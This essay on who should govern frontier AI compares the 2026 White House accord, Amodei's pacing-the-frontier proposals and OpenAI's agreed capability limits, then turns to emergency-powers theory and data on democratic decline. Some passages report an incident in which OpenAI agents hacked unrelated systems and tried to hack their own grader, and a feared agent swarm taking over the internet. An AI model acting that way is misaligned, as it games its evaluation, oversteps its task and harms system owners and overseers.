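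In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact sets out four layers of checks on the companies, some of them carried out by outside evaluators and independent board-level overseers, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The pact refers only vaguely to future laws. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

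On the day of the signing, Basu adds, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord relies on executives like these to police themselves. Independent directors or evaluators might have taken the warnings more seriously, but only if they had known about them and had the power to act.

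Federal proposals would not necessarily add that power. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes a White House framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. It was still a proposal in July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a different framework, which would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so an understaffed center would do little more than delay releases briefly.

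### Amodei's case for binding law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argues that Congress should hurry because legislatures are slow, though people often use that slowness as a reason to leave decisions to experts. In four years, he writes, AI models went from hardly being able to produce one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He accepts that governments are often right to move slowly, because they have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

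Anthropic had previously supported mainly disclosure laws. Amodei explains that nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have targeted the wrong ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. Requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while the policy left out some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a law than in a company's own policy.

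By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests found unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. The law would also need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

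This would answer the complaint that legislatures are too slow fairly well, because Congress would need to act only once to create an agency that could then judge each model quickly. But deciding what is "unacceptable" is a moral judgement, and if Congress doesn't define the word, the regulator will make that judgement.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for companies to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

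He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

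Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study today's models. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He said more time would also allow public deliberation, and that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

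Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under these principles, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), the government or licensed testers could block a company from training a model internally as well as from releasing it. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and they could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

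Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, though he finds Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Liability is a poor substitute for prevention when the worst accident could leave no survivors to sue, or cost more than the company is worth.

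Anthropic has slowed its own work without waiting for a law to require it. It postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and moved staff from capabilities research to safety. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. He points out that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

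### Limits agreed among the companies

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also give reasons to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on the limits. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

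OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A better model might give the correct word a probability of 1/10 and have a perplexity of 10. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) Perplexity depends on the text being predicted, so companies would have to agree on a common test. They would also have to decide what score was too good, which requires a judgment about how much danger to accept that can't be calculated from the formula.

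The education technology writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too dismissive if a company really has to stop until it can demonstrate safety. But how strict the rule is depends on who judges the demonstration. Rival companies would each have some reason to be lenient, because their own models will be next, while a regulator would not have that motive.

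OpenAI also argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement on limits would reduce one kind of competition, perhaps for good reasons, and give a few companies joint control over how fast the technology advances. Amodei's second step has the same problem, although he says some forms of coordination would need government support.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who can overrule them |
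|---|---|---|
| Present American practice | Each company | Congress, by passing a law |
| White House accord | The companies, within broad terms agreed with the president | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| Anthropic's voluntary measures | Anthropic | Anthropic can drop them; Congress could require more |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress, with a regulator applying the rules | Congress, by amending the law |
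| OpenAI's proposal | The companies, by agreement | The companies, unless a government takes part |

### Delegation, guardianship or neither?

Only Amodei's proposed law would clearly delegate authority, since Congress would grant it and could take it back. The other arrangements begin with power that companies already have because they own the computers and employ the researchers.

Congress can still override the companies, so they are not guardians in Dahl's sense, but that power may have little effect in practice. The public can lose control of a decision when companies move too fast for it to respond, much as Dahl thought it could through ignorance. If a company can build a model with a dangerous new ability in six months and Congress needs two years to respond, Congress will always be regulating an older model.

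Anthropic's reasons for building frontier AI also resemble a guardian's. Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build the technology, so a careful company at the frontier can make AI safer through its own models. It can also make AI safer by inspiring competitors to copy its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This is a claim to knowledge and good intentions. Unlike a guardian, he does not think these entitle the company to the final say. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a reason that does not depend on Anthropic's virtues.

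Mowshowitz objects that a company leading the race to the top must also race towards superintelligence, and that it draws its competitors into both races. If so, Anthropic's decision to compete affects how much time legislators and everybody else have. The defence that somebody else would build the technology anyway is weaker for a company that sets the pace than for one whose withdrawal would make little difference.

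### Who pays the inspectors?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but does not think the AI industry should shape its own regulation. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. For instance, Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does, so the requirement would cost its competitors more.

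Karpf's most specific criticism concerns embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those banks to accept supervisors, under threat of severe fines. An AI company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave.

Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned $80,000 for similar work alongside Anthropic's employees would eventually apply for jobs there, which would give them a reason not to annoy the company. If they earned as much as the employees, the money would probably come from people deeply invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen.

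Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges on METR, a research organisation that Amodei suggests as an evaluator. Gyges argues that METR is too small and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

Some of this criticism is unfair to Amodei. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and in September he called for governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. He would have had no reason to ask for either if he simply wanted the industry to regulate itself. The November proposal also keeps liability and stricter state laws, which could be expensive for Anthropic. And a rule can be good even if it favours the company that proposes it.

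The problem of pay is harder to solve, because it would remain even if Congress required companies to use evaluators. Government inspectors can also hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. Congress could reduce the temptation by charging every frontier developer a fee, paying inspectors well from a common fund and making them wait before joining a company they had inspected. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

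### Did the public agree to any of this?

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes the more basic objection that companies ask people how AI should behave, and governments discuss how to make it safe, but nobody has asked the public whether to build machines meant to replace human labour. Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process for a technology this important would start with that question. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise condemns AI companies for deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

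A defender of the companies can reply that free countries let people do what the law does not forbid. Nobody held a referendum before engineers built the first car or smartphone, and an inventor who needed the public's permission for every new idea would get little done. Legislatures also write property and company law, and can change it. On this view, the public has already agreed to let private firms develop new products, and can withdraw its agreement by electing people who will pass a ban.

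This reply is convincing for most inventions. It is weaker for frontier AI because the developers describe the danger as exceptional. Anthropic warned investors in the draft prospectus for its stock market flotation that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Investors could decline to buy shares, but nobody could opt out of the risk. A legislature's silence does not amount to approval either, because its members may not understand the technology or may not have got around to dealing with it.

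Still, consent cannot mean that everyone affected must agree, as a patient must agree to surgery, because one person could then stop a project that everyone else wanted. Getting everyone's consent to a delay would be just as hard. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and people who are ill now have a strong interest in faster medical research. Whatever a country decides, some people will face risks they did not choose. A government can offer them at most an equal say in the decision and, if it is reversible, a chance to reverse it.

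Lovely predicts that no public would choose to build such a technology. That may be right, but the result could depend heavily on the wording of the question. People might answer differently if a ballot asked about machines designed to take over their jobs than if it asked about machines that could cure most major diseases, although Amodei expects the same technology to do both. He cites a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI, and calls public concern about the risks a sign of democratic accountability "working as it should". But people can oppose unregulated AI without opposing AI itself, and their concern creates accountability only if it can make a politician lose an election or force a company to change its plans.

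Voters may soon have more influence through Congress. Parekh notes in a second post that Democrats will control both houses from January, after November's midterm elections. But people vote for a party's whole programme, so the result does not show what they want done about frontier AI.

Amodei has his own worry about democratic government, which is that a single government could abuse Anthropic's technology as easily as a single company could. He said this in September, when a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. Lovely quotes him as saying he might give it to "the right combination of governments." He then said he was unsure about "handing over" and suggested oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, which would take years to arrange.

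It is reasonable to fear that a government with a monopoly on very capable AI could use it for mass surveillance or to command weapons that would carry out any order, even an unlawful one, as Amodei warned in June. That danger is a reason to divide power over AI among legislatures, courts and several countries, but it doesn't give a company a better claim to that power. Amodei wrote that neither companies nor governments could safely have full control of AI, and that both needed checks.

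Timing is a more serious problem for his answer. Lovely notes that Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, while joint governance would take years. If both estimates are right, a few companies will make the most important decisions before a joint governing body exists. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to letting governments have a say in its use. A government would probably have seized that weapon. A law that let regulators block training could provide some oversight sooner, since only one legislature would need to pass it.

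### A thousand Americans

Companies have also consulted the public directly. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude's behaviour. If the sample is random, an exercise of this size can estimate the share of American adults who support a principle to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20.

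Measuring people's opinions does not give them power, though. Lovely objects that such exercises are little more than "market research", because companies decide whether and how to use what they hear. That discretion puts such consultations at level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale.

To reach level 2, Anthropic would have to announce beforehand that it would adopt the public's principles unless it vetoed them by a published procedure. It could still reject a principle that made Claude dangerous, but only openly. At level 3, the participants' decision would bind the company on an agreed subject, such as how Claude should discuss abortion or elections. A company might reasonably refuse to be bound by a decision on a technical safety question that 1,000 people had considered for an afternoon.

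In a podcast interview in February, Amodei suggested that "systems of representative government" might one day have input into Claude's principles. He said he would not do this yet "because the legislative process is so slow". That is a fair reason not to ask Congress to approve every revision, but it does not rule out a smaller body that could meet within weeks. In any case, "input" would still be level 1.

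Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. Amodei describes it as a form of separation of powers unusual in a private company. It may well restrain executives who put profit ahead of safety, but the public cannot choose or dismiss the trustees, so it does not raise the company's level on the scale.

The scale measures how binding a process is, not how much the decision matters. A company could give the public complete control over Claude's tone of voice and reach level 3 there, while remaining at level 0 on whether to train a stronger model. Lovely's complaint is about the second decision, and to meet it a company would have to let an outsider veto training before it began. Amodei's proposed law would give that power to a government or its licensed testers, but only over models that failed a safety or security test. The company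 could go ahead with a model that passed, even if most people would rather it did not exist.

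## Does an emergency justify suspending democratic control?

Suppose the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears starts spreading across the internet while a country's parliament is not sitting. Engineers tell a minister that shutting down every large data centre would stop the swarm, but would also cut off access to hospital records and card payments. No law allows the minister to order a shutdown, but many people who believe firmly in democracy would want the minister to order it anyway.

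The argument for letting a few people act without democratic control in an emergency has four premises:

1. The danger is real and grave.
2. Ordinary democratic procedure is too slow to deal with it.
3. A small group would deal with it better.
4. Ordinary government will return once the danger has passed.

Even if all four are true, suspending democratic control may be unnecessary, because a milder measure might work as well. The minister may need power over data centres for three days, but not the power to censor newspapers or postpone an election. Parliament could also have delegated the power beforehand, with limits and a right to take it back. A government suspends democratic control only if it leaves nobody outside a small group able to limit, review or end what the group does.

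If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Those odds might still justify suspending democratic control to avert a terrible danger. But if ordinary government does not return, the country may end up with a permanent ruler because of a temporary danger. This is an example of response risk, the risk that a measure against a danger will itself do serious harm.

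### From Roman dictators to the war on terror

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) explains that the Senate could propose the appointment to the two consuls, Rome's chief executives. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so consuls had good reason to resist unless the need was real. The dictator held the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He had to leave office after six months, and his term could not be renewed. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none broke that rule.

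The title later lost these limits. Sulla took it in 82 BC with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both commanded loyal armies, and nobody in Rome was strong enough to enforce the old rules against them.

John Locke wanted to give the executive some discretion without creating a new office. He argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that lawmakers cannot foresee everything, so where the law gives no direction, the executive may act for the good of society "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled". He called this power prerogative and thought it could sometimes justify acting against the law, as in pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The minister who shuts down data centres to stop a swarm would be doing much the same.

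Locke's prerogative lets a ruler act until the legislature can meet, which today might take a day. The ruler holds this power on trust, and Locke wrote that when rulers used it for their own ends, the people had to limit it by law. But he had no legal remedy for a ruler who abused it and refused to summon the legislature. The people could then only "appeal to Heaven", by which he meant resist.

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that democracies need a temporary form of dictatorship to survive. He studied how the United States, Britain, France and Weimar Germany had governed in crises, and concluded that no government can survive if it "excludes dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake". Just Some Readings' *Is America at Risk of "Constitutional Dictatorship"?* (2018) reprints his warning that people must always fear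 such a step and sometimes bitterly resist it. *Book Reviews and Notices*, a journal review of the book, reports that he drew up eleven rules for starting, running and ending a constitutional dictatorship. One of them, like the Roman rule, was that the people who will hold the power should never decide to create it.

In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." No law can list every possible emergency or say in advance what each will require, so somebody has to decide that the normal rules no longer apply. Schmitt held that no rule can govern that decision. According to Bonnie Honig's *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (2014), many of his followers think emergencies reveal that democracies talk endlessly and lack the power to decide.

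The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a more practical case. Their book on terrorism, *Terror in the Balance* (2007), argues that governments should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency, and that judges should not second-guess them. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they want Congress to defer too. They think the executive is faster and, on average, more competent on national security, and that judges and legislators who try to correct its mistakes are about as likely to make things worse as better. Their approach would mostly remove the checks that operate between elections, without requiring a government to cancel the elections themselves.

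### Who decides that there is an emergency?

Schmitt was right that no definition of an emergency settles every case. Nomi Lazar accepts this in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, but denies that a sovereign has to settle the rest. She argues that emergencies can be identified the way doctors diagnose most diseases, from a group of symptoms, mainly urgency and scale. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 clearly had both, while a snowstorm in Connecticut is a doubtful case. She points out that people also disagree about what equality means, yet nobody concludes that one person must decide. A government can declare an emergency, and others can then debate the declaration and hold the government to account.

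Whoever first declares an emergency still has considerable power, because other people will react before they can check the claim. But declaring an emergency need not bring the authority to manage it. This distinction matters a good deal for new technologies, because those best placed to see a danger often have an interest in how others see it. A company that detects a swarm of rogue agents may also have built them, which would give it reason to play down the danger. A security agency that expects to gain new powers has reason to exaggerate it.

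A legislature can decide in advance how much damage would justify overriding people's rights. Experts would then only have to report whether the danger has passed that threshold.

Lazar's deeper disagreement with Schmitt is about whether ordinary moral norms still apply in a true emergency. She reads him as holding that they do not, so a government cannot violate them. She thinks this view lets politicians do whatever they like. It also misdescribes normal life, in which states already limit rights for the sake of order every time the police arrest somebody. Urgency and scale change the balance between order and liberty, but she calls this "a shift and not a sea change". She also argues that emergencies are not very exceptional, citing a United Nations list of more than 90 countries that had one, officially or in practice, between 1985 and 1995.

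When a government quarantines a traveller, Schmitt's view implies that the traveller's right to move freely has lapsed, so there is nothing to complain about. On Lazar's view, the right still has force, so the government must have a good enough reason to override it and must stop when that reason no longer applies. She is equally critical of liberals who reject all emergency powers (powers to act outside ordinary legal limits or procedures in a crisis), because she argues that a state that collapses can no longer protect anybody's rights.

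Lazar writes that well-designed emergency powers, used within the limits of international law, need no special justification. A critic could worry that this makes such powers seem too normal, and that a government might take it as permission. But an ordinary arrest also needs a justification, which a court can test. If emergency detention had to meet the same kind of test, Lazar's view would constrain governments more than Schmitt's does.

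### Is democracy too slow?

Scarry, who considers nuclear weapons incompatible with democracy, thinks governments often falsely claim that an emergency leaves no time to deliberate. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she argues that people can act fast because they deliberated earlier. In a Boston Review interview with David Johnson, she said a community can build its deliberation into protocols and then follow them quickly. For example, a surgeon looks calm in a crisis because nine of the ten necessary steps are already familiar, which leaves room to think about the tenth.

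Honig summarises several of her cases. When a country trains its whole population in cardiopulmonary resuscitation, bystanders do not look for someone in authority when a stranger's heart stops, and fewer people die. Communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, sign mutual-aid contracts for floods, fires and droughts, and rehearse them every year. The contracts specify who will bring which tool, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and they would have no rope.

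Japan had about 300,000 neighbourhood associations at the time of the Kobe earthquake in 1995. They had never practised for an earthquake, but they had swept their streets and looked after children and elderly people. Scarry thinks this habit of taking responsibility carried over into clearing rubble. She counts the everyday work as practice, although one could also call the rubble clearing improvisation by people who knew one another.

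Scarry's most political example is Switzerland, where the law requires residents either to build a fallout shelter at home or to pay for a place in a public one. Swiss voters chose to keep this duty in a 2003 referendum. In a book extract published by Amnesty International USA, Scarry calls the principle "equality of survival". By her account, the United States spent billions of dollars on a shelter for the president inside a mountain in Virginia and nothing on shelters for the public. She adds that the president's escape could depend on ordinary drivers letting him through a traffic jam, though nobody has asked them whether they would.

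These cases show that fast action does not always need a single commander. But they mostly concern rescues, such as restarting a stranger's heart, where nearly everybody wants the same thing. Shutting down a data centre may save some people but harm others, and its owner may resist. A parliament could still settle much of this beforehand by deciding which centres to shut first and which hospitals must stay connected, and engineers could rehearse the plan. The minister would then need extra discretion only for whatever the plan had missed.

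Honig agrees with much of this but thinks Scarry relies too heavily on planning. Her counterexample is the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, which nobody had planned for and which the American government met with indifference. Politicians and some gay activists urged gay men to settle down with one partner. Douglas Crimp, an art scholar and member of the protest group ACT UP, replied that promiscuity had built the networks through which men shared information and cared for one another. Honig concludes that too much concern for safety can destroy ways of life that help people survive and are worth saving in themselves. She also points out that the institutions Scarry expects to make the plans are often far from treating everyone equally.

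ACT UP's members also learned the science of drug development and won a voice in clinical trials. Some wanted researchers to admit dying patients to trials because they could not wait for the usual process to produce a cure. Urgency was a reason to give the people affected more say, because the experts' procedures were too slow. The example has limits, because those patients were asking to risk their own lives. Honig's praise of risk is much less persuasive when an accident would kill people who never agreed to the risk.

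How long democratic control is suspended also matters. Lazar compares some emergencies to cancer, which can need urgent treatment for months. But she argues that the longer a threat lasts, the more chance a government has to pass well-considered laws about it, so emergency powers should have time limits. If parliament can meet in two days and pass a bill in another five, the need for speed justifies acting without it for a week, but not for a year.

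### Would a small group do better?

Posner and Vermeule's argument in *Terror in the Balance* depends on a trade-off between security and liberty. They imagine a frontier of policies on which a government cannot gain more security without giving up some liberty. The task is to find the point on this frontier where the combined benefit is greatest.

In an example with invented figures, an engineered virus has escaped from a laboratory. Isolating the known cases would confine 2,000 people and save 6,000 lives. Sealing off the whole city would confine a million people and save 9,000 lives. No available policy would save more lives than either of these without confining more people. Sealing off the city saves 3,000 more lives by confining 998,000 more people, or about 333 for each extra life. Whether saving those lives justifies the extra confinement depends partly on how long it lasts and who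 has to bear it.

Now suppose the government seals off the city and also jails 300 journalists who criticise it. This policy is below the frontier, because the arrests reduce liberty without adding any security. A judge could strike them down without having any opinion on how much freedom a life is worth. Posner and Vermeule would reply that such policies are rare. According to the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, they doubt that the American government has many ways left to increase security without reducing liberty. The Brennan Center questions whether a model that assumes rational decision-makers describes the real world well enough to support such claims.

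Posner and Vermeule also say that courts are more likely to make mistakes in a crisis than at other times, but that executives are not. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they add that courts are worse placed to correct failures of democracy during emergencies than in normal times. Suppose the executive gets 90 of 100 emergency decisions right, and courts would overturn 5 of the 10 bad ones. If every mistake is equally harmful, review helps as long as the courts overturn fewer than 5 of the 90 good ones. Someone who thinks judges do badly in a crisis will expect them to overturn more. But some mistakes are more harmful than others, and a court can begin with those that are hardest to correct, such as deporting the wrong person.

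Honig describes a case in which careful review was quick. After a series of bombings in 1919, the American attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer, had agents round up between 5,000 and 10,000 foreigners for deportation. Louis Post, the assistant secretary of labor, took control of the cases. He demanded better proof than a name on a Communist Party list and applied standards of evidence that normally only courts used. Within three months, he and two assistants freed at least 2,000 people, and perhaps as many as 6,000. Palmer wanted him fired, and a House committee summoned him to explain himself.

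Post's success counts against the idea that there is no time for due process. It is weaker evidence for relying on courts, which had mostly refused to interfere in such cases. The correction came from an official inside the executive who happened to know the radical left well enough to tell a philosophical anarchist from a dangerous one. A country cannot count on having such a person in the right office, and a small group chosen for its loyalty would be less likely to include one.

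### Will ordinary government return?

Rossiter's theory depends on a rapid return to normal government. In an introduction to the 2002 edition of *Constitutional Dictatorship*, William Quirk suggested that this premise no longer seemed to hold.

Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin, in an article also called *Constitutional Dictatorship*, contrast the American system with the Roman one. In the United States, the president usually announces the crisis and then asks Congress for new powers. Congress grants them and seldom repeals them, so later presidents can use them in quite different situations. Much of this power goes to specialised agencies. Their examples are the Federal Reserve in a financial crisis and the public health officials who can impose quarantines, and they call the result "distributed dictatorships". A country could therefore drift towards rule by experts without any one person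 becoming dictator.

Posner and Vermeule dispute the theory that emergencies work like a ratchet, with governments gaining powers in each crisis and never fully giving them up. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they object that the theory doesn't explain what would let these powers grow but stop them from shrinking. They also question whether a lasting change would be bad. In *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they add that emergencies have often freed countries from a deadlocked status quo.

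Inertia is one possible reason emergency powers outlast the danger. A law with no end date stays in force until a majority repeals it, and the officials who use it have reasons to resist repeal. If the law instead expires unless legislators renew it, their inaction ends it. Inertia would not produce a ratchet every time, but it explains how a power could remain in force even if few people still wanted it.

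It may also be unclear when a technological danger has passed. Ackerman notes that a war between states ends with a surrender or a treaty, while a war on terrorism has no such moment. Similarly, knowledge of how to make a virus does not disappear, and nobody can recall every downloaded copy of an AI model. For such dangers, a promise to restore ordinary government "when the emergency is over" sets no real time limit.

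### Breaking the law in public

Oren Gross, another legal scholar, proposes that in an emergency the law doesn't provide for, officials may break the law if they believe a grave danger requires it. They must openly admit what they have done, and the public then decides whether to approve their actions or let them face the legal consequences.

Under Gross's proposal, the minister would order the shutdown on Saturday night, announce it on Sunday morning and wait for parliament's verdict. The law would stay as it was, so the next minister could not cite this shutdown as a precedent. The minister would also take a personal risk, which should discourage anyone who is not fairly sure the danger is real.

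Ackerman objects that lawlessness may get out of control once officials treat it as a virtue. They could stir up more panic to win the public's approval, then keep ruling by decree. Gross's proposal also depends on a free press and functioning courts, and it cannot work for an action that stays secret. It therefore suits a single, visible act such as a shutdown much better than a years-long surveillance programme.

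The argument for acting without authority is strongest when the danger is unforeseen, even a few hours' delay matters, and the action is narrow. The minister then has a good claim to act before others can decide, but must still accept their judgement afterwards.

### Fast powers that others can take back

Legislatures can make such cases rarer by designing emergency powers in advance, as Levinson and Balkin recommend. A law on rogue AI agents could, for instance, activate the powers when two independent technical bodies confirm that software is spreading beyond its operator's control, and require parliament to convene automatically at the same time. Legislators would have to define the trigger precisely enough that it doesn't cover almost anything, but not so precisely that it misses a new kind of danger.

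Rome separated the person who declared an emergency from the person who used the emergency powers, but this is harder to copy when a government must act within minutes. Ackerman also thinks it would be odd to replace an experienced leader such as Winston Churchill just when a country most needs one. A government can keep its leader and preserve part of the separation by letting the leader act for a few days before somebody else must confirm that there is an emergency.

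A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so it constrains a government only as much as its renewal rules do. Israel's parliament could extend a state of emergency for a year at a time by a simple majority, and Ackerman notes that by 2004 the country had been under a state of emergency since its creation. Poland's constitution, by contrast, allows 90 days and a single extension of 60, so a state of emergency must end after 150 days. Ackerman warns that a government still facing a real danger after that would be tempted to break the law.

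His own solution is a "supermajoritarian escalator", which allows renewals but makes each one harder to win. In a legislature of 100 members, all of whom vote, it would work like this:

| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive acts alone | 1 week, or up to 2 if the legislature is not sitting | None | None |
| First approval | 2 to 3 months | 51 | 50 |
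| First renewal | 2 months | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal | 2 months | 70 | 31 |
| Every later renewal | 2 months | 80 | 21 |

The first vote that needs 80 members would come about six months and one week after the emergency began at the earliest (1 week + 2 + 2 + 2 months), and seven and a half months after at the latest (2 weeks + 3 + 2 + 2 months). In Ackerman's example, the legislature then votes 79 to 21 to continue the emergency, which ends because the vote is one short. Two months earlier, 79 votes would have been enough, because only 70 were needed.

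A governing party with 55 of 100 seats could approve the emergency alone, but would need 5 votes from other members for the first renewal, 15 for the second and 25 for each one after that. Ackerman expects a government that knows this to use its powers more cautiously from the start. The rising threshold also partly answers Posner and Vermeule's objection that frightened people cannot restrain their own fear, because it lets them act on their fear at first and requires wider agreement later, when they have had time to calm down.

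Ackerman would lower the number of votes needed to declare a new emergency only gradually, to stop a government from letting one emergency lapse and declaring another the next day. If renewal fails when it needs 80 votes, a new emergency would also need 80 at first, then 70 after two months, 60 after four and a simple majority after six.

Because the executive needs opposition votes, it has a reason to hide embarrassing facts. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would pick the one it disliked least. When the emergency ended, an inquiry led by the opposition would have a year to publish a report.

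The escalator works only if there is a real opposition. A party with 82 seats could renew an emergency indefinitely. In a closely divided legislature, 21 members could end one out of spite during a genuine crisis. Ackerman designed the escalator for terrorist attacks, which he thought could cause panic but did not threaten the existence of Western democracies.

A government that cannot find 80 votes for an emergency may also be able to get around the requirement by passing an ordinary law that grants the same powers with 51. Only a constitution can reliably prevent this. Ackerman thought an amendment had no chance in the United States and suggested an ordinary statute instead, which a later Congress could change. This loophole is a serious weakness for powers such as detention without charge. It matters less for the power to shut down a data centre, because parliament would have had more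 than six months to debate a permanent law, and a later majority could repeal it.

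## What happens in practice when governments take emergency powers?

The case for emergency powers rests partly on factual claims, such as that the powers save lives and that governments give them back. Researchers can test these claims against many emergencies. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014, according to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt.

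### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the chance of erosion were 2% in a normal year, for example, it would be 3.5% in a year with an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) draws on data from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate how democratic countries are. The ratings showed 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or breakdown. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy later collapsed in 86% of cases.

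In Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, which let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The emergency made this easier, but a leader who had just survived a coup attempt might have cracked down even without emergency powers.

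The same doubt applies to the whole comparison, because a crisis can lead to both a declared emergency and a decline in democracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 out of 1,000 years of democratic government contain a severe crisis, which raises the risk of decline that year from 2% to 6%. Governments declare emergencies in half of the crisis years and a tenth of the others. Declines would occur in 3.4% of the emergency years and 2.2% of the rest, making them about 54% more likely under an emergency even if the declarations did no harm.

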